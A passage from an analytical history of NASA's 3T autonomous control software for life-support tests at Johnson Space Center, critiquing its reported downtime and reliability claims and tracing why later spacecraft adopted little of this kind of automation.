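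The third row comes closest to 6. The developers may have divided the hours lost in one period by the length of a longer one, though they could also have rounded loosely or used a separate estimate. The difference matters little in practice, since even 9 hours a month is low for experimental equipment, but it suggests that nobody checked the figures closely against each other before publication.

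The choice of period matters more. The 282 days leave out the first weeks of unattended operation, the months of running in 2002, and spring 2000, when a failing power supply led the water team to run the equipment by hand. The two weeks of manual control after the repair come to 336 hours, four times the downtime in the published figure. Reporting on the formal test was reasonable, but the team had found and fixed some of the system's worst problems before it began.

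### What counted as downtime?

Bonasso and colleagues also report about 25 halts caused by hardware failure. If all of these fell within the 282 days and accounted for all 84 lost hours, they lasted an average of 3.4 hours each. That would leave no time for power cuts or network failures. At a rate of one every six weeks, six or seven network failures would have occurred in the period. If each left the equipment without control for three hours, together they would account for about 20 of the 84 hours, and the average hardware halt would fall to 2.6 hours.

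Staff could perhaps have replaced a disk or a sensor that quickly, but it is less likely that they could have done so for the whole list, which included the main feed pump of the reverse osmosis (RO) unit. The numbers are easier to reconcile if the developers counted only the hours when the control software was down, and not those when the software was running but the water equipment was out of service for lack of a part.

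The difference between the possible measures is clearest in particular situations:

| Situation | Was the control software running? | Was the system producing water? | Did somebody have to attend? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The RO was shut down for repair | Yes | Not after the stored condensate ran out | Yes |
| Staff replaced the evaporator's wick | Yes | Yes, from the RO | Yes |
| The sequencer stopped and the watchdog timers acted | Partly | Probably not | Yes, to restart it |
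| Staff ran the pumps by hand in spring 2000 | No | Yes | Yes |

A percentage based on one column could be accurate but misleading about the others. The first column is the most relevant for judging the software. A crew would care most about the second, and a mission planner allocating people's time would need the third.

Even with a clear definition, one percentage conceals how the lost time was distributed. Engineers call this kind of figure availability:

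*A* = *U* / (*U* + *D*)

Here *U* is the average time between interruptions and *D* is the average length of an interruption. The 84 lost hours could have been 14 interruptions of six hours or about 1,000 of five minutes. Both give the same *A*, but any one of the six-hour interruptions could have killed the bacteria, while the five-minute ones would probably have done no harm.

### Logs and outside reports

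Readers could answer most of these questions from a log giving the cause, duration and outcome of each intervention, but no such log appears to have been published for either test. Schreckenghost names four kinds of situation that required people to intervene in 1997, but does not say how often each occurred.

Bonasso and colleagues offered the control code and data logs for the entire water test to anyone who asked. Other groups used the data, for instance to build visualization tools and to develop methods of detecting abnormal operation, but this work was not designed to audit the original test.

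An audit would also have found gaps in the ordinary logs during the worst network failures, because the logging programs stopped whenever the message server crashed. A gap would help to date a failure but would not show what the pumps did during it. If the developers measured downtime from these gaps, they would have counted the hour between the sequencer stopping and the server crashing as normal operation.

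Manual actions would also be hard to reconstruct. Manual and automatic commands used the same procedures, so a record of a valve turning might not show whether a person or the software had ordered it. The controls team's emails may be the only record of why someone intervened.

No independent NASA evaluation of the control software appears to be available. The nearest equivalents are two papers on the water test by the people responsible for its equipment. Pickering and colleagues describe the system's design and first two months of operation, and Campbell and colleagues cover the performance of the subsystems. Both abstracts concentrate on water treatment and mention neither the control software nor the labor it saved.

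Some evidence about the 1997 software comes from outside the developers' accounts of the test. *Interactive Simulation-Based Testing of Product Gas Transfer Integrated Monitoring and Control Software* (Malin, Fleming and Hatfield, 1998) describes testing the software against models of the equipment. Such tests can expose errors in control procedures before the procedures are used in a real chamber, but they cannot measure how many hours people would spend at a console. Malin was also not a complete outsider, since Schreckenghost's 1999 paper credits her with monitoring the NASA contract for its work on human interaction with the software.

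### How far to trust the developers

The developers had reasons to present the tests favorably. Bonasso and colleagues call the use of 3T in the water test "a resounding success of applied AI", and several of them later sought support for related research. But they also published most of what is known about the dead bacteria, ruined membranes and memory leaks, and they would hardly have described these failures in such detail if they had wanted to hide them. Their accounts of particular events are therefore more trustworthy than their summary statistics, which have undefined terms and inconsistent dates.

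Some of the criticism also comes from the developers. Kortenkamp and colleagues wrote in 2001 that such systems performed well when operations were routine and properly coded, but failed in situations that nobody had coded for. Muscettola and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the existing control systems could not "demonstrate effective recovery from significant anomalies". The first paper proposed a new method based on machine learning and the second a different planner-based design, so both groups had a reason to stress the old system's limits. Even so, their criticism fits what happened in the water test, where people had to work out new responses to corrupted data, clogged tubes and failing hardware.

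Neither test had a comparison group, which is a more basic problem. No one ran the same equipment with conventional control software that had good alarms and remote displays. The 1997 test introduced automatic procedures at the same time as a new way of staffing the console, so the drop in hours reflects both changes. A simpler program might have saved much of that time.

The equipment and the software both changed during the water test, so the 98.75 percent figure applies to a series of slightly different systems, with programmers on hand to repair them. If the software had been left unchanged, it might have done considerably worse by December.

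### Feasibility and failure rates

One successful run is enough to show that something is possible, so the tests support the modest claim of Schreckenghost et al. in 1998 that the gas transfer test demonstrated the "viability" of this kind of control. The tests also revealed failures that a short trial would have missed, such as slow memory leaks and devices that gradually took longer to start.

Schreckenghost and colleagues later claimed more for the water test, saying that it demonstrated the approach's "reliability for long-duration operations". Reliability requires an estimate of how often failures occur, and the tests were too short to give a useful one for rare but dangerous events. The accounts of 1997 report no dangerous failure of the gas transfer software in about 75 days. If such failures happen at random at a constant rate of *λ* a day, the chance of seeing none in that time is:

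*P* = e^(−75*λ*)

The chance of a 75-day run without failures falls to 5 percent when *λ* is 0.04, or one failure every 25 days. So a clean 75-day run is weak evidence that the failure rate is low enough for a 600-day stay on Mars. To show with 95 percent confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in 600 days, engineers would need about 1,800 days without one, and they could not change the software in ways that affected the rate during that time.

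The reliability of the watchdog timers is similarly uncertain. If the sequencer stopped nine times after the team added them, and they protected the equipment every time, that record would not rule out a high failure rate. Timers that failed 28 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of nine successes in a row (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

Neither calculation covers the additional risks when a crew's lives depend on the software. In 1997 other equipment renewed most of the air, and in 2001 nobody had to drink the water. While the water system was being tested, Kortenkamp and colleagues wrote that one of the "biggest open research issues" was how such a crew could interact with the control system safely and effectively.

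## Did spacecraft life support adopt this kind of control?

The International Space Station did not adopt this kind of control for its life support. In 2019 Jones reported that the station's life support still had conventional low-level controllers, one for each processor, much like those in a crewed chamber test of 1966. The controls team's later work with 3T was on the ground. The team used the software to run more water equipment and used its sequencer to run prototypes of partly automated flight procedures.

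### Why the station went without a supervisor

NASA had expected the station to have supervisory control, in which a central computer adjusts the setpoints of the individual controllers. Jones quotes a 1982 planning document that called automation "a necessity" because regenerative life support has so many interacting functions. Around 1990, NASA and Boeing worked on a supervisor that would direct flows between subsystems and help diagnose faults.

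NASA then cut back the planned station in 1991, and its designers found supervisory control infeasible but still expected to add it as an upgrade. A 2004 specification required the station's water recovery system to detect faults, isolate them and recover automatically. In 2006, four years after the Johnson water test ended, NASA deleted the requirement because it was too difficult to implement. Jones does not connect this decision with 3T, which could shut equipment down safely but had no general method of diagnosis.

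Problems operating the equipment in orbit led NASA to focus on subsystems that were more reliable and easier to maintain. The agency's 2010 technology roadmaps left out life-support automation. It reappeared in 2015, but only as an example in the roadmap for robotics and autonomous systems.

Jones attributes the lack of progress mainly to how few life-support systems there were. Manufacturers have automated cars through decades of redesign, with about a billion now on the road, whereas NASA had only one operational regenerative life-support system. This explains why nobody refined the automation, but not whether it would have been worth having. Boulanger and Jones had already concluded in a 2003 paper that simple controllers were adequate and that advanced ones added complexity without a clear gain in reliability.

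The Johnson water test partly supports them, because a simple level controller beside each pump could have kept working when the sequencer stopped. But the scheduler for the nitrifier tubes shows that some automation above the level of a single pump was useful.

Storage also reduced the need for a supervisor in the 1966 test, where the chamber's air absorbed mismatches in oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity. Jones expects smaller stores and more complete recycling to require more capable control.

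Near Earth, people on the ground can do much of the supervisor's work. *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) describes station life support as controlled mainly from the ground, with some safety software on board. A full-time controller and an engineer in a back room sent thousands of commands a year. The crew could have carried out most of the procedures, but people on the ground did them whenever possible.

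Activating the air revitalization equipment was slow. The procedure was nineteen pages long, and for each command the controller had to find the right page on a separate display, press a button and check the reading. Having controllers do this work saves the crew time, so automation is less urgent on the station than it would be on a Mars mission with long communication delays.

### Criticism from the developers' own circle

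Some of the strongest technical criticism came from people who had worked on 3T. In 2005, Muscettola and colleagues, including Kortenkamp, wrote that routine control of life support was well within reach of existing techniques. Besides the problem of recovering from major anomalies, they found that the Johnson software did not convincingly control several interacting subsystems at once and did not coordinate the long-term use of resources with mission activities.

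Both points are mostly fair, because the water test needed little coordination and engineers did most of its planning. The 1997 planner saved oxygen for incinerator burns but did not have to plan around spacewalks or the crew's working day.

Their alternative used IDEA, an architecture from NASA's Ames Research Center. 3T has a different kind of reasoning in each tier, but IDEA uses planning throughout, even for quick reactions, and each cycle has to finish within a fixed time. IDEA developed from the Remote Agent, software that NASA had tried on the Deep Space 1 probe, and not from 3T.

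The first IDEA controller for life support ran only in a simulation of a lunar habitat. It kept the levels in a water tank and an oxygen tank within limits by switching equipment fully on or off. It controlled the two tanks independently, although the simulated oxygen generator used drinking water to make oxygen. If a command failed, the controller entered a fault state and did not try again.

At that stage, the new controller had therefore not solved the old one's problems with interacting subsystems or recovery. 3T's sequencer could at least try another stored method after a failure. Muscettola and colleagues called their results preliminary and planned to add retries and model the interactions between subsystems.

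### One fault under two kinds of control

In 2005, Biswas and colleagues from Vanderbilt University and the Johnson controls team compared 3T's procedural control with a model-based approach. In procedural control, people write what the software should do in each situation. In model-based control, they write equations for how the equipment behaves, and the software uses these to work out what to do.

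Vanderbilt's lowest-level controllers looked a short way ahead, predicted the result of each available setting, and chose the one with the highest utility:

*U* = Σ *w*ᵢ·*P*ᵢ

Each *P*ᵢ is a measure of performance, such as power use, and *w*ᵢ is its weight, from −1 to 1. Controllers at the next level managed the tanks between subsystems, and a supervisor at the top divided resources over the whole mission.

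Biswas and colleagues imagine a lunar mission in which the line that carries carbon dioxide out of an air-cleaning unit becomes partly blocked, so the unit needs more power to do the same work. The next two sequences are inferred from how each kind of controller works.

Under 3T's procedural control:

1. The sequencer compares the readings with limits that a programmer has set. While power use and carbon dioxide stay within them, it does nothing.
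2. When a reading passes a limit, the sequencer looks for a stored method that fits the situation, such as one that runs the unit for longer.
3. If no method works, it shuts the unit down safely and notifies the planner, which can schedule a repair.

Under model-based control:

1. The software predicts how much power the unit should be using. It can detect a difference from the actual reading before either value reaches a limit.
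2. A diagnosis program works out which faults would explain the difference, and the software updates its model to include the blockage.
3. The controller recalculates the utility of each setting.
4. The supervisor predicts whether the habitat can spare the extra power until somebody repairs the line.

The third step can be illustrated with invented scores from 0 to 1, a weight of 1 for carbon dioxide removal and a weight of −0.5 for power:

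| Heater setting | Removal before | Power before | *U* before | Removal after | Power after | *U* after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| High | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The controller would choose the high setting before the blockage and the low one afterwards, even though nobody had written a rule for a blocked line. But this depends on the weights: if power had a weight of only −0.2, the high setting would still score higher after the blockage, 0.72 to 0.66. People still have to decide how much each result matters, and poorly chosen weights may be harder to notice than a poor rule.

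3T and the Vanderbilt system each lacked something the other had. Biswas and colleagues write that 3T had no dynamic models for using scarce resources efficiently or for moving smoothly between control states. The Vanderbilt system had no procedures for specialized work such as recovering from a fault, and no meaningful user interface. It could calculate the best heater setting for a blocked unit but could not guide an astronaut through the repair.

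They proposed using the models to inform 3T's planner and sequencer and to control the equipment from moment to moment. In their imagined mission, the local controller first compensates for the extra power use by lowering the heater temperature slightly and adjusting the blower and pumps. By day ten, the unit has degraded so much that clearing the stored carbon dioxide will take five days instead of four. The planner then proposes a two-day repair and moves a spacewalk from day 18 to day 20.

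The habitat's commander rejects this plan because the spacewalk includes a communications experiment that depends on the positions of the Earth and Moon relative to the Sun, a constraint missing from the planner's model. The planner finds another solution, in which the crew skips exercise until after the spacewalk and then repairs the unit. The example makes a good case for letting people change a plan, but it is a design scenario, not a test.

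The evidence for the model-based half came from a simulated 90-day stay by four people. Drinking water fell from 650 to 150 liters, and the waste water tank never held more than 25 liters. The published graph of oxygen and carbon dioxide covers only about 100 hours, if its axis label is correct.

Biswas and colleagues concluded that this kind of control would allow much smaller tanks. They did not report running the same mission with 3T or with simple on-off controllers, so the simulation does not show how much of the reduction would come from the models. Real equipment would also have been harder to predict, and engineers or software would have had to keep updating the equations as the equipment aged.

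### Could long use have earned trust?

In 2005, Freed and colleagues gave a less technical reason for the slow adoption of advanced automation: mission managers did not trust it. NASA had intended the Remote Agent to control Deep Space 1 for the entire mission, but gave it only partial control for two weeks in a non-critical period. Another program, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, ran on a satellite only after the main mission was complete.

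The managers had some reason for caution. On Deep Space 1, a timing error between tasks running at the same time made part of the Remote Agent lock up. Formal analysis had already found similar errors in another part of the software that ordinary testing had missed. Freed and colleagues therefore recommended better verification as well as long use. They also suggested increasing the software's autonomy gradually, for instance by letting it adjust the timing of commands before it could change their order or choose between methods.

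They presented 3T as an example of how long use builds trust. They reported that the team had used it for water recovery since 1998 and was still using it in 2005 in follow-on tests of the post-processing system. Earlier life-support tests had involved different groups of users, so knowledge of the software's advantages did not carry over from one test to the next. The trust seems to have been limited to people who had worked with the software, which would make it hard to transfer to a flight program.

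Freed and colleagues report that after three months the water team accepted leaving the system unattended at night. A more detailed account by Bonasso and colleagues dates this to the end of the first month of the formal test. If the earlier date is right, the team did so before the system had watchdog timers, and for some weeks trusted the software more than it deserved.

Long use eventually exposed this weakness and gave the team time to correct it, which supports the argument that deployments improve software. It does not show that users' confidence is a good measure of reliability, because confidence can grow during a quiet month simply because a serious fault has not occurred yet.

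For the station, Jones's explanation seems stronger than distrust alone. A single flight system offers few chances to build a record, and frequent equipment failures would have required people's attention whether or not they trusted the software. Freed and colleagues warn that retrofitting manually controlled hardware for variable autonomy is costly and slow. Years of success at Johnson could not have removed that cost. Trust would matter more for a new spacecraft designed with the necessary sensors and motorized valves from the start.

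### Giving each step to a person or a computer

From 2006 the developers focused more on automating the written procedures that astronauts and ground controllers already used. In *Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost report that NASA had tens of thousands of these procedures for the shuttle and station. Computers could display the station's procedures but not interpret them well enough to carry them out.

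The team developed a format called the Procedure Representation Language (PRL). It kept the readable instructions but added the commands and readings each step used, and the conditions that had to hold before, during and after it. Controllers had previously learned much of this information through training, so writing it down could help people as well as software.

By 2008, as Schreckenghost and colleagues describe, a person could give each step one of three settings before running the procedure:

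- Manual: a person carries out the step and tells the software when it is complete.
- Consent: the software asks for approval and then carries out the step.
- Automated: the software carries out the step as soon as its conditions are met.

The available instruments and NASA's flight rules limited the choice. A valve without a motor had to stay manual, and a rule could require human approval for a particular command. Each procedure contained both manual and automated methods where both were possible, so changing a setting did not change the procedure. Schreckenghost and colleagues argue that this would avoid the cost of certifying the procedure again. One drawback of the consent setting was that a refusal ended the whole procedure instead of letting the person do that step by hand.

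The 2007 work applied the idea to a water distiller made by Honeywell. One procedure filled its cold loop with purified water. It first checked that the distiller was turning at 1,200 revolutions a minute, then applied a vacuum, opened two valves, waited for the loop to fill and closed the water valve, all within 60 seconds. If an engineer chose to do this manually, the software would still check the speed first.

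| Paper | Task | What it ran on | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | First three steps of a station power-fault procedure | A simple station simulation | The software executed the steps after the team translated them by hand |
| 2007 | Several dozen procedures for the distiller | Real equipment at Johnson | Tests planned for that spring and summer |
| 2008 | A station procedure for a tripped power switch | A detailed station simulation | It worked with all 16 steps manual and with eight automated |
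| 2008 | Commands for Centaur, a humanoid robot | A simulation and the robot | The team had evaluated five of 16 procedures |

None of these was a flight test. Schreckenghost and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that automating half the steps saved time, mainly because nobody had to search through displays for each reading and command. They did not measure how many errors people made under each arrangement.

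The power procedures and the distiller work have a documented link to 3T because they used the RAPs sequencer. The Centaur tests used a newer program that could run PRL directly. Jones also describes a separate redesign of 3T in 2007, in which small controllers built into the distiller replaced large racks of computers. It included spare controllers that could take over after a failure, which addressed a weakness of the earlier water system.

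The new approach suited the way NASA already worked, but it was less ambitious. In the station procedures that the team studied, a person still had to notice a fault code and open the right procedure. Automating the steps would save work after that point, whereas the water system's software had monitored for faults and responded overnight without anyone having to start it.

### Later software for habitats

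NASA continued to test more complete control on the ground. *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System*, by Aaseng, Frank and colleagues, describes a demonstration at Johnson from about 2018 of software for running a habitat with no crew aboard. NASA was then planning a small station near the Moon that would be empty for long periods.

The demonstration combined three flight computers, a power system and a simulated life-support system for air. Every five minutes, a power controller sent the Vehicle Systems Manager a forecast of the energy available over the next two hours. The manager used the forecast to choose which equipment to run, and returned a schedule that also ranked the equipment by importance. If part of the power system failed, the power controller switched off the least important equipment first, and the manager made a new schedule.

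Aaseng and colleagues ran eight scenarios, some with faults, using 13 real and simulated loads. They report that every application worked as intended. The software coordinated life support with a shared resource, and Muscettola and colleagues had considered such coordination a weakness of the Johnson systems. But the scenarios centered on a 55-minute period without sunlight, so they could not reveal problems like the slow leaks and drifting sensors that had caused trouble in the water test.

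The paper defines the term PLEXIL, an execution language that PRL had also drawn on. This shared language does not establish that the habitat software descended from 3T. Similar layers do not establish it either, because Honeywell demonstrated layered control of station life-support processors in 1987, before 3T existed. Jones describes another layered design, from UTC Aerospace Systems in 2018, that would use probability models to isolate faults, but its prototype was still being designed.

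Maintenance was still a central concern in Zaccarine's 2024 dissertation, *Characterizing Self-Sufficiency and Habitability for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Operations*. Zaccarine interviewed and surveyed life-support specialists and compiled 24 attributes to consider when designing equipment that a crew can maintain. Zaccarine treats dependence on Earth as a current limitation that new onboard capabilities will have to overcome.

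Zaccarine also defines autonomy differently from the Johnson team, treating the habitat and its crew as a single autonomous system that must be able to operate for a period without outside help. The Johnson water system was not autonomous by that definition, because it relied on an engineer on call. On a distant mission, the crew or the software would have to do that engineer's job.
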